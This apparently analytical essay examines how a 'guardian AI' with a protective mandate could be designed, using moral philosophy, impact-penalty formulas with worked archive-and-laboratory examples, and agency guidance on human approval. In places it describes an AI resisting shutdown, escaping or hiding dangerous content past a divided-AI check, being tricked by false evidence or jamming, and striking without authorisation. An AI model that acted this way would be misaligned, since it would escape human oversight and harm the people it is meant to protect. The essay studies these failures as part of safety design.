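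*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) would base machine ethics on a different distinction, between Kant's duties of right, or justice, and his duties of virtue. It argues that designers of moral machines should focus on duties of right. For Kant, an action is rightful if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. He treats the general duty to help others as a duty of virtue, so a machine built this way might have no duty to rescue strangers. A mandate could still give it an enforceable duty to help the people it had undertaken to protect, as a contract does for a lifeguard.

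### Governments that stand by

A guardian AI for a whole society resembles a government more than a lifeguard. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between acts and omissions makes no moral difference for governments. Their example is the death penalty. Some studies at the time claimed that each execution deterred many murders, about 18 by one estimate. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that if such findings are right, a government may be obliged to execute murderers, because refusing leaves more innocent people to die.

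Their reason is that a government, unlike an individual, can't step back from private violence. It always has some policy on crime, and each possible policy leads to some number of murders. If it chooses a policy that leads to more, it can't say that it had nothing to do with the extra murders.

Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She doubts the deterrence studies but directs her main criticism at the moral argument. She accepts that governments have special duties to protect people, but denies that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. She argues that an execution is a purposeful killing, and that an unjustified one is also an unjust punishment. She adds that the argument would commit its supporters to other brutal or disproportionate punishments if those deterred enough crime.

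A guardian AI is always running some policy, and even "do nothing" is a policy that somebody chose after comparing it with others. Sunstein and Vermeule are therefore right that such an agent has no neutral position. This shows that the guardian must answer for the deaths it allows, but not that it may kill to prevent them. Steiker explains why an agent with a strong duty to protect can still face a separate constraint on how it does so.

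The analogy also limits what a government could authorise a machine to do. If a state may not kill an innocent person to deter five murders, giving the job to a machine doesn't make the killing permissible.

### Harming attackers

A guardian AI would often have to act against people who are about to hurt others and who, unlike bystanders, can be liable to harm. On a common view, the harm must still be necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it, and other people may inflict it to defend the victim, as a police officer does when she shoots a gunman. This view explains how a guardian could observe a strict constraint on harming and still stop an attack by force. The penalty doesn't explain this, because it can't represent liability.

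For example, if a laboratory's owner is about to release a deadly virus, he may have no complaint when the guardian destroys his laboratory. He does have a complaint if a lock would have stopped him just as surely. The night cleaner inside the building has threatened nobody, so the guardian would need a much stronger justification for a strike that killed her, even if the owner's liability covered everything the strike did to him.

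Cases in which nobody intends harm are more controversial. Woollard discusses Antti Kauppinen's argument about a conventional car heading towards an innocent bystander. Kauppinen thinks a neutral third party who can redirect the car must do so, even if this kills the driver, because the driver is responsible for creating the risk. He thinks people who use driverless cars are also responsible for the risk they create, and concludes that these cars should shift danger from outsiders to their users. By this reasoning, a guardian could make the owner of a risky laboratory bear the harm from an accident before it let the harm fall on strangers.

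Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but thinks other facts may too. In the case of the conventional car, it seems to her that it matters whether the driver would count as killing the bystander if the car hit him, and she thinks he would. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can therefore help determine who is liable, as well as what the guardian may do.

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White draw a related distinction between people who are involved in an impending crash and people who are not. They criticise rules that only require a car to minimise harm, because such rules treat both groups alike, and they would add constraints that protect the uninvolved. A guardian with similar constraints could choose between a laboratory's owner and his accomplices by counting harms, but could not simply include harms to the neighbours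 in the same count.

### One harm to prevent five

The constraint is hardest to accept when the guardian could prevent five murders only by murdering one innocent person. If murder is so bad, it seems odd to require an agent to allow five murders rather than commit one. Yet ordinary constraints also forbid committing one wrong to prevent more wrongs of the same kind. Hurley's *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction* gives the example of a person who ought not to break a promise even if breaking it would lead two other people to keep promises they would otherwise break.

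Some consequentialists try to capture such judgements by ranking outcomes differently for each agent. As Hurley describes this approach, an agent can have stronger reasons to minimise her own violations than to minimise everybody's. Suppose designers make a guardian count each murder it commits as 10 and each murder by anyone else as 1. It won't kill one person to prevent five murders by others, since 10 is more than 5. But it will kill one person to prevent itself from killing two people later, since 10 is less than 20.

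This is worse for a machine that runs as many copies, because the designers have to decide whether each copy counts the other copies' murders as its own, and that choice has little to do with the person a copy might kill. A copy that counts them at the full 10 will kill one person to stop two other copies from killing one each, but it won't if it counts them as murders by strangers.

Kamm (2024) describes a view that avoids the problem, on which constraints are rights that each person holds against others and that reflect the status of persons. An agent may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect those rights. The five potential victims have the same right, but it is their murderers who would violate it. This holds whether the agent is a person, a machine or one of a thousand copies. A guardian AI that observed this constraint would not commit one murder to prevent five.

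But the constraint can't forbid every harm that saves more people. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Kamm says the challenge is to explain what the constraint on harming amounts to if it permits this. A guardian AI that operated floodgates could face the same choice if a flood was heading for five houses and it could send the water towards one instead.

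According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that it makes no difference which group a threat is heading towards. Kamm replied with a version in which five people are on each track. If Parfit were right, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it alone, but it seems clear that she must leave it alone. So if saving more people can justify turning the trolley, the difference between doing and allowing harm still counts against turning it. The guardian should likewise leave the flood alone when there are five houses in each path.

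Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, later decided that the bystander must not turn the trolley. She imagined that the bystander could also turn it onto herself, which few people would do, and argued that someone who wouldn't make that sacrifice isn't entitled to impose it on a stranger. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such extreme sacrifice, but the reasons to minimise the damage remain. A machine guardian that can divert the flood onto its own hardware usually should, and if it can't, it isn't sparing itself at the stranger's expense. Thomson's comparison then gives no reason against diverting the flood onto the stranger, but the stranger still has a claim not to be harmed.

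### The paralysis argument

A guardian AI takes a great many actions, which exposes it to the paralysis argument, a general objection to the distinction that Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill set out in 2021. Everything people do has remote effects they can't foresee. A short drive slightly delays other drivers, which can change whom they meet and which children are born, and some of those children's descendants may kill or be killed. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people seem to have a strong reason to do as little as possible.

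According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that an act's chance of preventing distant deaths does not fully offset an equal chance of causing them, because doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. Suppose each act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a distant death and the same chance of preventing one. If a death the agent causes counts ten times as much as a death it prevents, the expected effect of each act is as bad as 0.009 deaths. For an AI that took a million small actions a day, the daily total would be as bad as 9,000 deaths, so it would do better to switch itself off.

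In reply, Unruh argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) that if an act doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of harm, doing harm by it is no harder to justify than allowing harm. Ex ante risk is the risk before anyone knows how things will turn out. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's one-sentence summary reverses her condition, which would leave the problem unsolved.) A short drive is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill her, so its remote effects give the driver no special reason to stay at home. A driver who speeds past a school does increase particular children's risk, so the constraint still applies to him.

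A reachability penalty can produce either result, depending on whether designers truncate before or after averaging over possible futures. Suppose an action in the two-archive town has a 1% chance of causing a fire that destroys archive A and a 1% chance of preventing one. If designers truncate the penalty in each future and then average, the harmful future contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the helpful one contributes nothing, so a hundred such actions add up to the penalty for burning an archive. If they average the reachabilities first and then truncate, the two chances cancel and the penalty is 0.

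Averaging first is closer to Unruh's view, but it can cancel a risk to one person against a benefit to another. If an action has a 1% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of saving another, it increases the first person's risk, and she could reasonably object. Chances should therefore cancel only when they concern the same person. The formula compares states of the world, so it can make this distinction only if designers describe each person's survival separately.

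### Mistaken forecasts

So far we have assumed that the guardian knows what would happen. Often it won't, which is the first practical reason for restraint. Suppose a guardian watches 10,000 laboratories, one of which is planning an attack. It recognises 99% of real attackers and wrongly suspects 1% of harmless laboratories. It will then almost certainly suspect the guilty laboratory, but also about 100 harmless ones. If it destroys every laboratory it suspects, it will ruin about 100 innocent owners to stop one attack.

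If the attack would kill a million people, an agent that only counted losses might accept this. A constraint on harming would require evidence against each owner, and at this stage each is about 99% likely to be innocent. The guardian could still warn the police, inspect all the suspects or lock their doors for a day, because a false alarm would then do little harm. The risk of error therefore supports a strong constraint on destructive acts much better than it supports a permission to do nothing.

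Philosophers who accept constraints often think that the constraints give way when enough is at stake, a view called threshold deontology. This view is dangerous in a guardian AI, because its whole job is to avert catastrophes and it would often believe that the threshold had been passed. Somebody could also trick the AI into destroying a rival's laboratory by feeding it false evidence of a coming epidemic. A constraint with no threshold would protect the rival even if the AI believed the evidence.

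Restraint also makes a guardian more predictable. If people know that it will never attack anyone who isn't threatening others, they can live near it without guessing what it forecasts. But attackers could exploit this predictability by putting innocent people inside a laboratory as shields, or by breaking their plan into steps that look harmless until it is too late. A designer who adopts the constraint has to accept that some preventable attacks will succeed.

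The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an advanced AI that followed a standard form of deontology, which includes moral rules of this kind, need not be especially safe. He holds that an AI can be moral without being safe, or safe without being moral, and that designers should prefer safety where the two conflict. The arguments above give some reason to agree. An AI could follow a rule against doing harm while letting an epidemic spread, conclude from bad evidence that an innocent person was liable to be attacked, or stop protecting people because it had accepted the paralysis argument.

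His argument means that designers need to justify the constraint by how a particular AI will behave, rather than assume that a rule that works for people will also make a machine safe. It doesn't show that they should drop the constraint.

### What developers have written down

Anthropic has adopted a version of the asymmetry in a document it uses to train its Claude models. It introduced the document in *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026. The document mostly explains values instead of listing rules, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, it keeps some absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints". One of them forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026).

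The hard constraints restrict what Claude does but don't give it goals to promote. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's constitution* that Claude must never help with a biological attack, but that the constraint doesn't direct it to prevent such attacks by others. Claude can therefore satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing to act. They call refusal a null action, although they warn elsewhere that unhelpfulness has downsides. The hard constraints are like a penalty with an inaction baseline in that doing nothing never violates them.

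The document also gives Claude special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and places many limits on intervening against harms that nobody has asked it to address. The reasons are largely practical. The Decoder reports that Anthropic ranks human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgement for now because current models may have flawed beliefs, gaps in their values or too little context. A model with these faults could do a lot of damage if it intervened on its own initiative.

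Somebody would have asked a guardian AI to address the harm, so the limits on uninvited intervention would apply only to dangers outside its mandate. The hard constraints would still restrict how it dealt with the dangers it was asked to address. The document might not apply to such a system at all, because Askell and Carlsmith wrote it for Claude models in general use and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

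## How could the penalty be changed to fit a protective mandate?

Designers have to change or remove the baseline to make an AI lose reward when it fails to protect someone. Weighting states, requiring human approval or dividing the work between several AIs can make a guardian AI safer or more useful, but these measures don't give it a reason to protect anyone.

The calculations below again use the invented town with two archives and a laboratory, whose owner is about to burn both archives. Unless stated otherwise, they use truncated difference and undiscounted reachability, and apply to the last moment when the AI can stop him.

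### A competent protector as the baseline

Designers could redefine the null action as what a competent protector would do if given the AI's instructions. An AI that stopped guarding would then depart from this baseline, and the penalty would cover whatever the protector would have saved.

The table gives the penalties when the protector would lock the laboratory, and when it has no lock and would have to destroy the building.

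| What the AI does | Baseline: switched off | Baseline: protector locks the laboratory | Baseline: protector destroys the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Locks the laboratory | 0 | 0 | No lock available |
| Destroys only the laboratory | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Destroys the laboratory and archive A | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The penalty now applies to standing by and to using more force than necessary. A competent protector would have saved archive A, so destroying it along with the laboratory counts as a loss.

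Krakovna and colleagues wanted a single baseline that would suit every task, and this change gives that up. Protecting archives requires different actions from protecting hospital patients, so somebody would have to write separate instructions for each.

Designers could avoid some of this work by training a simple protective program and using its behaviour as the baseline. The AI would be penalised for preserving less than the simple program would have, but not for losing anything that program would also have lost.

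Mistaken instructions can also remove the penalty that would discourage a harmful action. If the protector is wrongly instructed to destroy a harmless laboratory, the penalty for destroying it falls from 0.5 to 0. Sparing the laboratory has no penalty either, so even a small task reward for destroying it would be enough to make the protector do so.

### A short list of protected things

A second option keeps the ordinary penalty for most of the world and adds another for a short list of protected things, measured against their condition when the AI started work. If the list contains the two archives, letting both burn adds 0.75, because only one of their four possible conditions remains reachable. Destroying the laboratory still has the ordinary penalty of 0.125. With β at 10, the AI loses 7.5 points by standing by and 1.25 by destroying the laboratory, so it will stop the owner even if its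 task reward is zero.

The agent still has a reason to wait, because the ordinary penalty for destroying the laboratory falls as the fire approaches. Suppose it would certainly succeed if it acted 50 steps before the fire, when that penalty is 0.273, but might be too late if it waited until the end. If it doesn't discount later penalties, it will wait as long as the chance of being too late is below about 24%. Making the penalty for the protected list ten times as heavy lowers this threshold to 2%.

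Designers should use relative reachability for the list too. If they only checked whether the starting state was still reachable, the AI would have no reason to save archive B once archive A had burnt. Krakovna and colleagues found this failure in a puzzle with boxes and coins. Collecting a coin made the starting state unreachable, so an agent rewarded for reversibility left as many boxes stuck as an agent with no such reward.

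The drawback is that the AI again has a reason to interfere with what people do to anything on the list. If the town council votes to copy archive A's records and demolish the building, the AI gets a penalty of 0.5 for letting the work go ahead. It can avoid this penalty by locking up the demolition equipment, and it isn't penalized for doing so. A list of people would be more dangerous. The AI would have a reason to keep a dying patient alive after she had refused treatment. A list of names drawn up at the start would also leave out everyone born later.

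An AI could infer part of the list from how people have arranged their surroundings, but Krakovna and colleagues expect this kind of method to cause interference too.

### Heavier weights for what matters

Equal weights make the penalty for destroying the laboratory the same as for burning an archive. Designers could correct this with the state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest, so that each lost state adds its own weight to the penalty instead of 1/8. Suppose each state's weight is the product of three numbers, one for each building. An archive contributes 0.9 if intact and 0.1 if burnt, while the laboratory contributes 0.1 if intact and 0.9 if destroyed. The penalty is then 0.9 for burning a safe archive and 0.1 for destroying a harmless laboratory.

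With the ordinary inaction baseline, standing by still has a penalty of 0, however heavily the designers weight the archives' states. Those states are unreachable in the baseline too, so the weight is multiplied by a difference of zero.

The weights do make the AI act sooner. With β at 10 and a known date for the fire, an AI that would earn 3 points for stopping it now acts at once instead of waiting until the last moment, because the threshold for immediate action has fallen from 5 points to 1. But the owner of a harmless laboratory loses the same amount of protection. If the AI would mistakenly earn 3 points for destroying his building, the penalty no longer stops it, because it has also fallen from 5 points to 1.

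Weights help more when designers combine them with a protector as the baseline. If the protector would have locked the laboratory, the penalty is 0.99 for letting both archives burn, 0.91 for destroying the laboratory with archive A, and 0.1 for destroying only the laboratory. With equal weights, the first two had the same penalty, although the second saves an archive. To get this better ranking, the designers must decide, or teach the AI, how much each loss matters.

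### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues propose a bonus for future tasks because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. This reason for caring about side effects doesn't start from harm. The bonus is calculated as if, at each step, the current task could end with probability 1 − γ and a new one begin from the current state. By default, every possible state is equally likely to be the new goal.

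Robot planning has a similar idea. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a short-sighted planner moves a white block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again for the next task. A planner that accounts for the expected effort of future tasks puts the block straight into the white region, which takes slightly more effort at first.

For a guardian, the result depends on whether the bonus uses a baseline. Without one, the bonus in the laboratory example is the share of the eight states that the AI can still reach. It is 0.25 if the AI does nothing, 0.5 if it destroys the laboratory and 1 if it locks the door. This gives the AI a reason to protect the archives, and to do so by locking the door rather than destroying the laboratory.

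Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world with two states that shows how strong this reason is. Applied to a single archive, the default action lets it burn, and the alternative keeps it safe for another step. An intact archive leaves both kinds of future task possible, since the agent could still burn it later, while a burnt archive leaves only one. The agent therefore keeps the archive safe if:

F(intact) > (1 − γ) × F(burnt)

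F is the probability that a future task will require the archive to be in that condition. At γ = 0.99, the agent lets the archive burn only if tasks that need it burnt are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it intact.

The same incentive would make a guardian collect keys and resist being switched off. The version with a baseline removes this incentive by adding an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only once both agents have completed it. So if the baseline policy is to do nothing, locking the door earns 0.25, the same as standing by.

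However, the proof that this removes interference in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, holds for any baseline policy. So if designers use a competent protector as the baseline, the AI cannot increase its bonus by abandoning its protective role.

Attacks are rarely certain, and the proof doesn't cover chance events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone if that happens, and to leave the vase unbroken if it doesn't. The baseline would therefore have to contain the same chance events as the real world, and they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

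If chance events are drawn separately in the actual and baseline worlds, the method gives a guardian AI odd incentives. Suppose the baseline policy is inaction and the owner has a 10% chance of attacking the archives. For a task that needs the archives intact, the expected bonus is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the AI stands by, because the archives must survive in both worlds. If the AI locks the door, the expected bonus is 0.9, a gain of 0.09. The gain rises to 0.25 if the attack is 50% likely, but it is 0 if the attack is certain, so the bonus then gives the AI no reason to prevent it.

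Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task. If a guardian earned 1 point for stopping the fire, this rule would set β just below 8 under the ordinary penalty, and the guardian would act only at the last moment. Armstrong and Levinstein warn more generally that there may be no safe setting between those that make an AI do nothing and those that make it dangerous.

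### Human approval for irreversible acts

Designers could instead keep the penalty and require a person to approve any irreversible defensive act. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advise organisations not to let an AI agent take high-impact actions without prior human approval. Singapore's government gives similar advice in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which counts permanently deleting data and making payments as irreversible actions. In the town, the AI could lock the laboratory on its own but would have to ask before destroying it.

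The six agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For a guardian, the penalty would be a bad test of which actions those are. Suppose the AI had to ask before any act with a penalty above 0.3. It would need approval to destroy a harmless laboratory, at 0.5, but not to destroy a dangerous one at the last moment, at 0.125. It would also fail to ask if it wrongly believed that an attack was certain. The approval rule should therefore cover every use of the bomb, whatever the AI forecasts.

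The incentive to wait is a problem here too. If approval normally takes 20 steps, the AI has no reason to ask earlier than 20 steps before the fire, and the town could lose both archives if the reviewer is slow. Designers could require the AI to report a threat as soon as it detects one. People could then also review a decision to stand by, which they would never see if the AI only had to ask before acting.

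Current guidance favours holding back when there is no time to ask a person. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds a time limit for reviewers and a route to somebody else if the first reviewer is unavailable. Holding back makes sense for an office assistant, whose delay usually does little harm, but a guardian that holds back may lose the thing it was built to protect. These six agencies currently recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out using one as a guardian.

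Letting the AI strike when nobody answers would also be dangerous, because somebody could jam its communications and then trick it with false evidence. The agencies describe a similar trick, the "confused deputy", in which a person with few privileges gets an agent with many privileges to act for them. But if the AI can't strike when nobody answers, a real attacker can jam its communications before lighting the fire. A lock reduces both dangers, because the AI can use it without approval and it gives a person time to decide.

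When no reversible means would work, people could approve an irreversible action in advance, within set limits. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits. A town could similarly authorize its guardian to destroy one named laboratory during one week if two independent sensors detect an attack and the lock fails. The guardian could then act within seconds, but only in emergencies that somebody had foreseen.

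Approval also has to involve real judgement. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to approvals without real checking, and IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who answer very quickly or almost never refuse. These signs are hard to interpret in an emergency, when a good reviewer has to answer quickly and a reliable guardian would seldom deserve a refusal. Drills with false evidence would better test whether the reviewer was still checking.

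### Dividing the job

Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. Their penalty treats preventing a catastrophe as impact, so a single AI would not aim the laser. They therefore divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one.

Each AI is penalized only for its impact in the possible worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so Alice and Bob can each give the correct coordinate without having a large impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or hide something dangerous in her answer, that would have an impact even with Bob switched off, so the penalty would still discourage it.

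The method would let designers keep absolute difference, which discourages an AI from gaining power but also penalizes rescue. In the town, a single AI would get a penalty of 0.75 for locking the laboratory. Suppose the lock instead needs two codes, each from a different AI, and each AI's penalty is calculated as if the other were switched off. One code alone would not lock the door, and the archives would burn anyway, so each AI's penalty is 0. A small task reward is then enough for each AI to supply its code, and the two codes lock the door.

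The same calculation would apply to a bomb with two codes. Neither AI's penalty covers what the codes do together, so the safety of the result depends on the people who chose to build a lock and asked for the codes.

Alice and Bob also must not find out about each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to act as though the other were off while observing that it was on, and their behaviour would become undefined. Alice might avoid this by designing a helper that follows general rules for having a low impact. But a rule such as "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" would pass her test, and Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such rules.

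A guardian that has to watch, talk and respond to surprises could rarely be divided this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating high-risk agents from one another, which would help, but they warn that an error in one closely connected agent can spread to the rest. Armstrong and Levinstein note that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

### Combining the changes

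The table compares the changes when designers use each one alone.

| Change | Penalizes failure to protect? | Invites interference? | Needs human values as input? | Works under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent protector as baseline | Yes | Where the instructions call for it | Yes, in the instructions | Yes |
| Starting state for a protected list | Yes, for the list | Yes, for the list | Yes, to choose the list | Yes |
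| Weighted states, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes, in the weights | Yes, but gives no reason to act |
| Future tasks, no baseline | Yes, by reducing the bonus | Yes | No, if all tasks are equally likely | Yes |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | No | Not in a deterministic world | No, if all tasks are equally likely | Yes, but gives no reason to act |
| Human approval | No | No | Yes, from the reviewer | Only with reversible means or advance approval |
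| Divided job | No | No, beyond the assigned job | Yes, to choose the job | Only if people prepare it in advance |

The most promising combination uses a competent protector as the baseline and requires human approval for irreversible acts. The designers would define the protector as one that locks the door if it can, otherwise asks permission to destroy the laboratory, and leaves it intact if nobody answers. If the reviewers would have given permission, an AI that never asks gets a penalty of 0.375 for letting the archives burn. If nobody answers, the AI gets no penalty for leaving the laboratory intact, because the protector would have done the same.

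The penalty would still do little to stop an unauthorized strike. When nobody answers, the archives burn in the baseline, so destroying the laboratory without permission has a penalty of only 0.125, which a modest task reward would outweigh. Designers would therefore need to enforce the approval rule outside the reward, for example with hardware that won't release the bomb without a valid credential.
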